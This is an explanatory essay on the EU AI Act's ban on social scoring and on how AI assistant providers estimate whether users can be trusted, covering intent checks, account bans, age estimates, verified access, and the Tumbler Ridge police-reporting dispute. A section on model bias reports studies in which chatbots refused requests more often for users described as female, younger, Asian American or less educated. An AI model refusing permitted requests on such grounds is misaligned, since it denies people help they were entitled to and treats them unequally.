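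The prohibition can also apply when one body produces the score and another acts on it, a position the Commission bases on the SCHUFA judgment. A public authority that buys creditworthiness scores from a company is responsible for how it uses them, and the company may be responsible for supplying them.

The ban can apply even when the worse treatment is mild. The Commission distinguishes detrimental treatment, which causes some harm, from unfavourable treatment, which only requires that someone fares worse than others. Singling a person out for an extra fraud inspection is unfavourable even if the inspector finds nothing. Rewards can count too, because favouring some people for housing or employment support disadvantages others. China has told its cities to replace penalties with rewards, but that change alone would not be enough to avoid the ban.

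### Unrelated or disproportionate

A score that meets all the earlier conditions is still legal unless it fails one of the two final tests.

Under the first test, which reflects the objection to context transfer, the Commission asks whether the data came from a part of life with no apparent connection to the purpose of the score. One of its examples is a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from behaviour on social platforms, performance at work or a spouse's nationality. Another is a job centre that decides who gets support based partly on marital status, chronic illness or addiction, much as Poland's did.

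The second test weighs the severity of the treatment's effects against the seriousness of the person's behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, an agency scores families to find children at risk, and officials remove children from parents who have done little more than miss a few doctor's appointments or get traffic fines. Protecting children is a legitimate aim, but the response is far too severe. Treatment can also be "unjustified" because it has no legitimate aim.

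Some practices fail both tests. One of the guidelines' examples closely follows the Dutch childcare benefits affair, including the families' loss of normal payment plans. In another, a government rates citizens on their friendships, online activity, shopping and whether they pay bills on time, then makes it harder for those with low scores to travel, borrow, rent a flat or find work. European law clearly forbids this second system, which is the popular picture of Chinese social credit, although China never built it.

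### Forbidden and permitted scores side by side

The guidelines give examples of lawful scoring as well, and several make natural pairs with the forbidden ones.

| Subject | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tax checks | A tool selects returns using income and assets, but also social habits and internet connections | A tool uses only data relevant to tax, such as income and assets |
| Insurance | A life insurer sets prices using unrelated spending data from a bank | A car insurer charges more when a device in the car records speeding, in proportion to the risk |
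| Rewards and penalties | A municipality withdraws benefits from residents with low trust scores, based on things like volunteering and overdue library books | An online shop offers faster refunds to loyal customers who return few items |
| Loans | A credit agency decides on a home loan using unrelated personal characteristics | A lender uses income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as consumer credit law requires |

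In the tax example, most of the data in the forbidden tool is relevant, but a few unrelated facts are enough to make it illegal if they help determine whom it singles out. The tax authority could fix the tool by removing those facts, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

The insurance examples differ in how directly the data measures the risk. Speeding causes accidents, and a driver who dislikes the higher premium can slow down. A customer's purchases may indicate something about their health or habits, but the customer did not expect a life insurer to see them and may never learn which ones raised the price.

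The municipality and the shop both reward people for good conduct. The shop uses its own purchase and return records to decide how to handle returns, and everyone else can still get a refund in the usual way. The municipality combines conduct from many parts of life, and its residents can lose public benefits or face more surveillance for putting the rubbish out on the wrong day.

Ordinary platform ratings are mostly outside the ban. The Commission regards a driver's or host's average rating as a summary of individual human opinions that need not involve AI. But ratings can fall under the ban if a platform combines them with other information and has an AI system analyse them. Companies may also score customers for fraud using relevant data such as transactions, and platforms may profile users for safety under similar conditions.

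### Is a simple scorecard an AI system?

The ban covers only AI systems, so two scores that treat people the same way can differ in law. The Act defines AI systems as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce an output. This excludes rules written entirely by people, such as Suining's table of points or a court blacklist that only checks identity numbers. A neural network clearly counts, but it is unclear whether the ordinary statistical methods that lenders have used for decades do.

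Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, sorts systems by how much the data shapes the path from input to output:

| Level | What the data determines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write the whole rule | A fixed table of points |
| 1 | The weights in an equation whose form people chose | Logistic regression |
| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Automatic selection of the facts to include |
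| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | Decision trees |
| 4 | Even how the system represents its inputs | Large language models |

Rotterdam's welfare model, with its 500 decision trees, is at level 3 and almost certainly an AI system. France's new benefits model uses logistic regression, so at least that part of it is at level 1, where the law is unclear.

The Commission issued separate guidelines to clarify the definition, but Poretschkin finds them confusing. They appear to exclude systems built on established methods such as logistic regression, on the ground that these can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". According to the Act's preamble, however, the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing.

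The drafting history does not settle the matter either. The 2021 proposal listed general statistical methods among AI techniques, and critics complained that this would cover a lot of conventional software. The Council replaced the list with explanations that named logistic regression as a kind of machine learning, but the final text names no such method.

A good reason for the definition to include scorecards, at least those built from data, is that the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, and lenders often use logistic regression for it. If the definition excluded such methods, the Act would not apply to much of the industry that lawmakers evidently had in mind.

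Poretschkin also argues that regulators have to examine the whole process of building a score. One of the paper's illustrative scorecards subtracts 4 points for a monthly income of up to 3,000 and 29 points for two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late. An analyst might have chosen those income bands by hand, or software might have found the bands that best separated good borrowers from bad. The second method involves more inference, but the finished scorecards could look identical, and an applicant would have no way to tell which method was used.

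A scorer could therefore try to avoid the ban by replacing its machine-learned model with a hand-written table that penalises the same people. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply, but the AI Act might not.

### When are two contexts unrelated?

The final text does not define "context", so it remains unclear where one context ends and another begins, a problem that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in the first draft.

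The Commission's "apparent connection" test depends on whether the data is relevant rather than where it came from. This is easier to apply, but it raises the question of whether a statistical correlation is enough to make data relevant. Developers normally include a fact because it improves the prediction. If correlation is enough, any fact that improves the prediction counts as related, and the first test forbids only models that use data with no predictive value.

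The forbidden examples suggest that the Commission wants more than a correlation. An internet connection or a spouse's nationality might well help predict overpayments in some datasets, but the guidelines still treat them as irrelevant. The scorer would presumably need to explain why the fact bears on the decision, as American regulators asked car insurers to do with credit records.

The Commission is not consistent about this. It says that decisions about resettling refugees or finding them work may use data on their behaviour in a camp, because that data is relevant and migration law provides safeguards. But obeying camp rules seems a weak guide to how someone would do in an ordinary job. If a refugee's obedience is related to employment, it is hard to see why a claimant's performance at work is unrelated to welfare fraud.

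Laws for particular industries can reduce the uncertainty. For example, a lender that uses only the data the Consumer Credit Directive allows has a strong argument that the data is relevant. Landlords choosing tenants rarely have such rules, so they and their applicants have much less guidance.

### Does the exception for lawful evaluation empty the ban?

The Act's preamble adds that the ban should not affect "lawful evaluation practices" that serve a specific purpose and comply with EU and national law. Read literally, this looks circular, because the ban would apply only to practices that other laws already prohibit. A government could also protect its own scoring system by passing a law that authorises it.

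That reading is probably wrong. The exception appears in the preamble, and the Court of Justice has long held that a preamble cannot override the articles that follow it. The European Commission also says that a lawful evaluation must draw on data from a related context, and that any worse treatment must be justified and proportionate. These conditions mirror the ban's own tests, so the exception permits little that the ban doesn't already allow.

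Read literally, the exception would have protected the scheme in the Dutch childcare affair. The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule for years, so the harshest part of the treatment complied with national law as the judges then understood it. But the Commission presents a nearly identical system as a clear example of forbidden scoring, so it cannot think that a national court's approval is sufficient.

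The exception still lets police combine data on people's behaviour from several contexts if it is relevant to preventing or investigating crime and the resulting treatment follows criminal and police law. But Article 5(1)(d) separately bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The Commission's examples include a police tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. The ban does not cover software that helps an officer assess someone against whom there is already verifiable evidence.

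Governments and campaigners have disagreed about which existing systems the social scoring ban covers. In December 2024, the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on the ban's conditions, asking for examples and for points that needed explaining. Campaign groups wanted a broad reading that would include welfare algorithms already in use. Amnesty International argued in 2024 that Denmark's system for detecting benefit fraud might be social scoring, because its models look for unusual living arrangements and foreign ties. The Danish benefits agency rejected the claim.

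Under the Commission's guidelines, checking whether benefits are correctly paid is a legitimate aim, and a public authority may use relevant data to do it. But the guidelines also count an additional inspection as unfavourable treatment and list several familiar welfare indicators as irrelevant. On that reading, most European welfare models could continue, though some would have to drop part of their data.

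The guidelines may help claimants most on the burden of proof. When a regulator checks a system, the Commission expects the provider and the deployer, each within its own responsibilities, to show that the practice is justified. They should explain how the system works and where its data comes from, and show that the data is lawful and related to the purpose and that any penalty is proportionate. An authority that kept its risk model secret, as the Dutch state did with SyRI, would fail to justify its practice. A company facing a large fine might still argue that non-binding guidelines cannot relieve the regulator of its duty to prove a violation.

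### Credit scores and the high-risk rules

Using an AI system to produce credit scores is high-risk even if the scores pass the tests. Other high-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits, setting prices for life and health insurance, and selecting job applicants. Software for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the credit scoring category.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Banks that use a high-risk system for credit scoring must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. The Commission expects that following these rules will help lenders show they are not doing social scoring, since much of the evidence would be the same.

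Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed delaying them until technical standards were ready, and to 2 December 2027 at the latest. In June 2026, Parliament voted to postpone key dates, according to Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026). The regulation also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It does not change the ban on social scoring.

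The ban already applies to the worst credit scores, and the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply to all of them. The AI Act's detailed requirements for permitted credit scores will not apply until the end of 2027.

The high-risk list also has gaps. In a 2025 consultation, respondents told the Commission that the list does not clearly cover systems for screening tenants or for deciding who can have a phone or energy contract. Experian was selling its Dutch scores for such purposes. Respondents also asked why the list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. The Commission promised to clarify some of these points and to monitor the area, but did not propose extending the list.

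### Who can enforce the ban, and since when?

Sources disagree about when enforcement began. FPF dates it to 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) dates it to 2 August 2026. The Act's own timetable, in Article 113, accounts for the difference:

| Date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans themselves, including the one on social scoring |
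| 2 August 2025 | The rules on penalties, and the duty to name national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's rules on supervision, including powers to investigate |

For a year, the Act provided for fines but gave authorities no powers to look for violations. A country could grant those powers through national law, and someone harmed by a banned system could rely on the ban in a national court.

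The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that means up to €140 million. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever limit is lower, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €700,000. The maximum data protection fine, for the most serious violations, is 4 percent of turnover or €20 million.

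However, the Act lets each country decide whether and how far its public authorities can be fined. Most of the Commission's examples of forbidden practices involve tax offices, welfare agencies and municipalities. In a country that exempts these bodies from fines, a regulator could still order them to stop using a system, but only companies would face the largest penalties.

National authorities enforce the ban on social scoring. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers concern a different part of the Act and do not cover enforcement of the ban.

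The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. In its first review, completed in May 2026, it reported that most of the national governments at its consultation saw no need to amend the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They also said they had very little practical experience to draw on. The meeting took place in May 2025, three months after the bans took effect, so their answers provide almost no evidence of whether the social scoring ban works.

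The review also covered 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025. The Commission looked more closely at about 30 percent of them, and roughly two-thirds of those were relevant to the bans. The only clear gap it found concerned sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. Several incidents involved algorithms that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud, which led to needless investigations and violations of their rights. The Commission classified these under the high-risk rules, although its guidelines describe some very similar systems as social scoring. This may be only because the incident reports were too short to show what data the algorithms used. But it suggests that regulators will often be able to choose between banning a welfare algorithm and supervising it, and may prefer supervision.

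Denmark was the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The bill, in the Danish legal database Retsinformation, let inspectors visit premises, test AI systems there with help from independent technical experts, and call on the police if necessary. Inspectors could also issue orders and publish their decisions.

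Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Agency for Digital Government, is responsible for the social scoring ban, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. It also handles the bans on manipulation, on collecting facial images from the internet and on reading emotions at work. In September 2026 it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices. The industries it inspected included telemarketing, where software that reads employees' emotions is probably a more likely concern than social scoring.

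Other countries were slower, and in May 2026 the Commission reported that governments were still choosing their authorities, less than three months before the supervisory powers began. As of early December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have fined anyone for social scoring under the Act, and no court has ruled on what counts as an "unrelated context". The few penalties for scoring in Europe, such as those against Experian and Uber, have been imposed under data protection law.

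### Texas and UNESCO

Texas has a similar ban, but only for government. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids state and local bodies to use AI to give people a social score that leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to their behaviour. Much of the wording closely follows the EU's, but Texas adds a third ground by also banning scores that may infringe a right under the constitution or other law. This would cover a score that punished someone for attending a lawful protest, with no need to show that the punishment came in an unrelated context.

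The Texas law bans a system only if the agency using it intends to assign a social score, and an agency could deny that intent by calling its system a fraud check. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the violator 60 days to comply. The ban doesn't cover credit bureaus, insurers or platforms, and neither did the ban in the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the most widely accepted rule, a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The recommendation is not legally binding, and it is also the vaguest of the rules, with no definition of social scoring. China adopted it eight months after its new five-year plan had again called for a stronger social credit system.

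## How do AI assistants and their providers judge whom to trust?

An AI assistant often can't tell from a question why someone is asking it. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a drug is lethal. To prevent misuse without refusing everyone, providers rely on user trust estimates. A user trust estimate is any judgment by an assistant or its provider of how likely a user is to misuse the service.

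These judgments arise at several points, and their effects range from one cautious reply to a permanent ban. No published source shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google combines them into a single trust score for each user. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described most of the layers in its own documents:

| Layer | Data used | How long it counts | What can follow | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
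| Reading of intent | The current conversation | Usually until the conversation ends | A refusal or a less detailed answer | Explain the purpose |
| Earlier conversations | Recent chats with warning signs; saved memories | Saved memories last until the user deletes them | More cautious answers | Delete saved memories |
| Flags on developers' apps | Requests, grouped by company or by end user | Usually seven days from warning to cut-off; blocks on end users have no stated end | Delays, errors, blocks | OpenAI cannot currently lift a block on one end user |
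| Account record | Flagged chats and patterns of behaviour | No stated limit | A ban, or a report to police | Appeal to OpenAI |
| Age estimate | Signs that the user is under 18 | Until the user proves their age | Teenage restrictions | Show a photo or identity document |
| Identity check | Government ID and account security | While the account meets the rules | Fewer refusals on cybersecurity | Sometimes apply again |

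### Reading intent in one conversation

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to have. By default, Claude should treat a user as a fairly, but not unconditionally, trusted adult member of the public. It should not assume bad intent on thin evidence.

Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. It can help with other requests even if most senders have bad motives, because they could do little damage with the answer.

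This policy is mostly about messages rather than people. Claude may refuse a student's question about a pathogen even if nothing about the student looks suspicious. The student loses only an answer, not an account, but loses it because of what a few strangers might do, which is a mild form of judging people by their group.

What a person says can make Claude more or less willing to help. Claude should help someone who asks how to reset the password for an online bank account, but not someone who adds that the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal her money. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medicines, though Claude should bear in mind that people sometimes lie about being doctors. Anthropic also gives guidance on weighing users' wishes against those of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude. An operator such as a hospital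 could tell Claude that everyone using its system is a clinician.

OpenAI takes a similar approach to violence. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that could enable an attack but to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons, without operational detail where necessary.

### What carries over from earlier chats

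A message that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a pattern, and OpenAI has worked on recognising such patterns within long conversations and across separate ones. On 30 October 2026 it announced that when a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information that people could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

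This helps because someone planning an attack is unlikely to put the whole plan in one message, so judging each conversation separately can miss it. But a novelist who has spent a week writing about a school shooting may also get vaguer answers on another subject. If ChatGPT doesn't say that the earlier chats are the reason, the novelist has no chance to explain them.

ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini can also store details from past conversations to make their replies more useful. Users can delete these memories or turn the feature off. No published source shows that any of the companies uses memory to calculate how far to trust someone, but saved details could still affect how an assistant treats a user. For example, an assistant may answer a question about overdoses more fully if it has a saved note that the user is a nurse.

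### Flags, warnings and bans

When another company builds an app on OpenAI's models, OpenAI receives the app's requests but may not know which person sent each one. Its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, rate the requests by risk. If they repeatedly rate a company's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails the company a warning. If the high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the company's access to the model, so a few bad users could cause everyone else to lose the app.

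To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers send a safety identifier with every request. This is a stable code for each end user, which the developer can make by scrambling an email address or account number, so OpenAI can recognise the same user without learning who they are. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back a reply while it runs more checks, and it blocks the identifier from its models when it is highly confident of a violation. It may currently restrict or block identifiers over risky or suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

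Safety identifiers make the response more proportionate because they let OpenAI penalise one user instead of all of a company's customers. Their weak point is that mistakes are hard to correct. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a biology student blocked by mistake could convince the app's developer and still not get back in. Life science researchers can apply in advance to a special access programme for less restricted models, which may help them avoid a block but doesn't let them appeal one.

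ChatGPT users have more protection. OpenAI says its automated systems look for signs of harm in what users write and do, and that trained staff then assess whatever the systems flag, taking into account the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer study, or decide that the user's offence warrants a ban. OpenAI may then close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones.

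People can appeal against these decisions, and OpenAI reviews the appeals itself. Its account doesn't mention a deadline for an answer, an outside body that could overrule the company, or a limit on how long an old flag counts against someone. Human review is most valuable when the reviewer can actually reject what the software found. When drivers challenged Uber's fraud checks in Amsterdam, the company failed to show that its reviewers could do this.

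Anthropic's help pages described a more gradual response in 2025. The company could temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly broke its rules, then remove the extra filtering after a period with few or no violations. Making the penalty temporary gives people a reason to change and limits the damage from a false flag. But Anthropic could keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as violations, and keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Those scores rate individual messages, but seven years of them would be useful for rating a person.

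In 2025, Google's rules for developers using Gemini let the company keep prompts and replies for 55 days to look for abuse. Authorised employees could examine flagged material. Google could contact the developer, limit or suspend their use, or, as a last resort, close the account.

### Guessing a user's age

An age estimate concerns what could harm a user as much as what the user might do. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. The system came into use in January 2026 and uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what times of day it is active. In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of some American account holders from information such as their searches and the videos they watched.

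According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI plans to apply its stricter limits on misusable information to all users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this will reduce the practical information about weapons that teenagers can get.

Some adults will face these limits by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that a system identifies 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of those restricted would be adults.

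An adult can at least correct this error by proving their age. As of October 2025, OpenAI used an outside service, Yoti, which could ask for a photograph or a government identity card, according to *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The company said it deleted the data as soon as the check was complete. The center worries more about smaller companies, which may be tempted to use such data for advertising. It notes that Character.AI, a popular chatbot service, reserved the right to share user data with advertising partners.

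The adult must therefore either accept a less useful assistant or hand over a document. That's a fairly small burden for most people, but not for someone who lacks identity papers or who uses an assistant to discuss something anonymously.

### Identity checks that unlock more

Unlike the layers described so far, which restrict users who look risky, verified access restricts everyone at first and lets people prove that they qualify for more access.

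OpenAI started with organisations, announcing in 2025 that they would have to verify their identity before using its latest models, probably with a government photo ID from an employee, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that this checked organisations but not individual users, and argued that the threat of misuse called for profiling users as well.

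OpenAI has a particularly good reason to want more information about its users when they ask for cybersecurity help. A network's defender and its attacker may both ask a model to find the same flaw, and the wording of the request may reveal nothing about intent. Refusing both would leave the flaw in place, but helping both would also help the attacker. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders.

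The programme is now called Daybreak Access, and its two main tiers are Blue and Red. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from some models, but OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on the more capable Astra model unless the user has Red access. Organisations need separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

Individuals must pass checks that include a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that verified accounts need the company's strongest protection against takeover. Otherwise, a thief who got into one would be trusted as if they were its owner. Organisations instead fill in an intake form and make formal statements about themselves, which OpenAI makes part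 of the contract.

Verifying people's identity makes them easier to hold responsible and makes a ban harder to get around, but it doesn't show that they have good intentions. OpenAI evidently doesn't consider verification sufficient, because requests from approved users can still be refused or blocked if they look high-risk or too ambiguous.

Failing the check is less serious than a ban, since the person keeps ordinary ChatGPT and all their chats, but the decision is hard to contest. According to OpenAI's help page, support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. Some people can try again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current rules, again without a guarantee. Independent researchers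 may find this harder than a bank's security team would, especially in regions where the programme is unavailable.

### Do models trust some people more than others?

If assistants judge intent from what people write, it matters whether they also react to age, gender or religion. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, tested this with five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5, and 1,000 human participants. In 43,200 simulations, the models read descriptions of invented people and decided how far to trust them, for example by rating a manager, choosing how much to lend a business owner or deciding how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied in how competent, kind and honest each person seemed, and in the person's age, gender and religion.

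Models and humans both treated people who seemed competent and honest better, but the models reacted more strongly. When a manager's description changed from low to high competence, the models' ratings rose by 3.58 points on average and the humans' by 1.57. For integrity, the increases were 3.22 and 1.28. The humans also tended to see someone as good or bad in general, while the models judged each quality more separately.

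In some tasks, the models were also more biased than the people. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. Jewish applicants got about $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christian ones, depending on the model. Donations were up to $1,700 larger when the person described was 60 instead of 20. These effects appeared mainly in the two tasks about money. The models showed little demographic bias when they rated managers or chose babysitters, and its size and direction varied between models.

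The models in this experiment made loan decisions about people described to them, which is different from deciding whether to refuse a request from their own users. Earlier studies tested such refusals directly. In 2024, Li, Chen and Saphra gave invented user biographies to GPT-3.5, then an ordinary ChatGPT model, and asked for information that it might refuse to give. It refused more often when the user seemed to be younger, female or Asian American. Its refusal rate also varied with the American football team the user supported. In the same year, Poole-Dayan, Kabbara and Roy found that Claude 3 Opus declined about 11 percent of factual questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with under 4 percent when it had no biography.

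All of these models are now out of date, so the figures can't show how today's assistants behave, but they do show that the problem isn't confined to one company or one kind of task. Providers could test each new model by sending the same requests from users who differ in a single trait, counting the refusals and publishing the results. The Rotterdam journalists used this method to find what their city's welfare model was penalising.

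### Tumbler Ridge

The strongest case for watching an account over time comes from a school shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then six people at her former school, five of them children. About two dozen others were injured, and she then killed herself (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

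Eight months earlier, in June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged her account. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder summarises. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The Republic reported that OpenAI's test at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company decided that the conversations did not meet it.

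The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company found a second account only after the attacker's name became public. A ban can stop a company's product from helping with an attack, but it does little to protect the people in danger if the user is still determined to attack and nobody outside the company knows.

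O'Leary also said that OpenAI had made its rules for contacting police more flexible and would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Under the new rules, a risk can be imminent and credible even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time. This addresses a weakness in the old test. OpenAI reviewed the account eight months before the attack, so a reviewer looking for an imminent plan might have found none even if the danger was real.

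OpenAI and the plaintiffs dispute who decided not to call the police. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March. Families of seven other victims followed in April. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised that month for not alerting the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Thirty more complaints in September alleged that OpenAI's investigators had found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the department in charge of public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that department took no part in the decision and that public relations played no role.

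British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*). The Government of British Columbia (2026) describes the threats as explicit, while OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. Outsiders can't yet judge between these accounts because, according to the province, OpenAI has refused to hand over the chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

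### How many people should a company report?

It seems obvious in hindsight that OpenAI should have made the call. It is harder to say what rule it should have followed, since it couldn't know which of its flagged users would go on to kill someone. Suppose an assistant has 500 million users, and 50 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the other users would flag about 5,000 people who aren't planning an attack, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be correct.

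Reporting all of them would do more good than harm only if the harm to each innocent person were less than about 0.9 percent of the benefit of each correct report. If a correct report saves several lives, the harm from a short conversation with a police officer is well below that limit, but the harm from an armed search of someone's home might not be. The benefit is smaller if the police have no grounds to act, or if the attack is months away and they close the file.

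Human reviewers reduce false alarms by ruling out novelists and people asking about the news, but they can't rule out someone who writes in earnest about hurting a person and would never do it. These users may be the ones who most need to talk, and some will stop if they think the assistant could lead to a police visit. OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to calm users in distress and direct them to help, which it can do only if they are still willing to write.

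These costs are a reason to set the threshold carefully, but not to abandon the estimates. Without any record of accounts, OpenAI would have had no decision to make in June 2025. A company that reads each message in isolation is also likely to miss people whose intentions become clear only gradually. But companies are now under pressure to report more, because one that stays silent before a massacre faces dozens of lawsuits, while a person who gets an unnecessary police visit may never find out that a chatbot company prompted it.

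OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. To judge whether 200 is too many or too few, outsiders would need at least the number of accounts reviewers considered, the figures for earlier quarters, and how often police found a real threat.

OpenAI makes these reports on its own initiative, but governments also ask it for data. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) limits disclosure to cases with valid legal process or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files and 28 emergency requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the same period, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child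 sexual abuse material. American law requires companies to report that material when they find it, but leaves most decisions about threats of violence to the companies.

Anthropic also reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). One was from a user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbots, objects that Anthropic had published no threshold for either decision.

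Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people checking these safety systems are those who profit from them, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. In June 2026, Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, which would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). The bill includes protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (Global News, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027.

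## Is an assistant that estimates users' trustworthiness a prohibited scorer?

Usually it is not, as long as the provider uses the estimate only to prevent misuse of its own service. No court has decided the question, but paragraph 177 of the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act lists a similar case, an online platform that profiles its users for safety, as an example of legitimate scoring. The EU's ban on social scoring does not cover this profiling if the data is relevant to the context and purpose, and if any harm to the user is proportionate to the gravity of their misbehaviour.

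A marketplace that suspends a seller for repeatedly listing counterfeit goods fits this description easily. An assistant is harder to fit, because someone may use the same account to fix a work spreadsheet, understand a blood test and write to an estranged brother. Treating all of this as one context would let the provider use anything the person has ever typed, so the ban's test for unrelated contexts would exclude nothing. But if every subject is a separate context, the provider can't connect a question about explosives with a threat from the day before, and making such connections is the main reason to look at more than one message.

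The Commission's test of an "apparent connection" between the data and the purpose suggests that a provider may look across subjects for evidence of a particular danger, but may not turn everything it finds into a general opinion of the user. A threat against a colleague is connected to the risk of violence even if the user made it in a conversation about a divorce. A diagnosis of depression has no apparent connection to whether someone should get help securing a network. The guidelines also warn against using data from unrelated contexts in a way that leads to generalised surveillance, and searching every chat for signs of bad character would probably do that.

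Assistants that act on people's behalf make it harder to keep information from one context out of another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an assistant that books a medical appointment. It may have to share the patient's medical history, but it should not share their financial information. The paper argues that the AI Act handles such cases poorly because its data rules assume that someone can define the purpose in advance. An assistant with access to a person's inbox also gives its provider evidence about them that they never chose to type into a chat.

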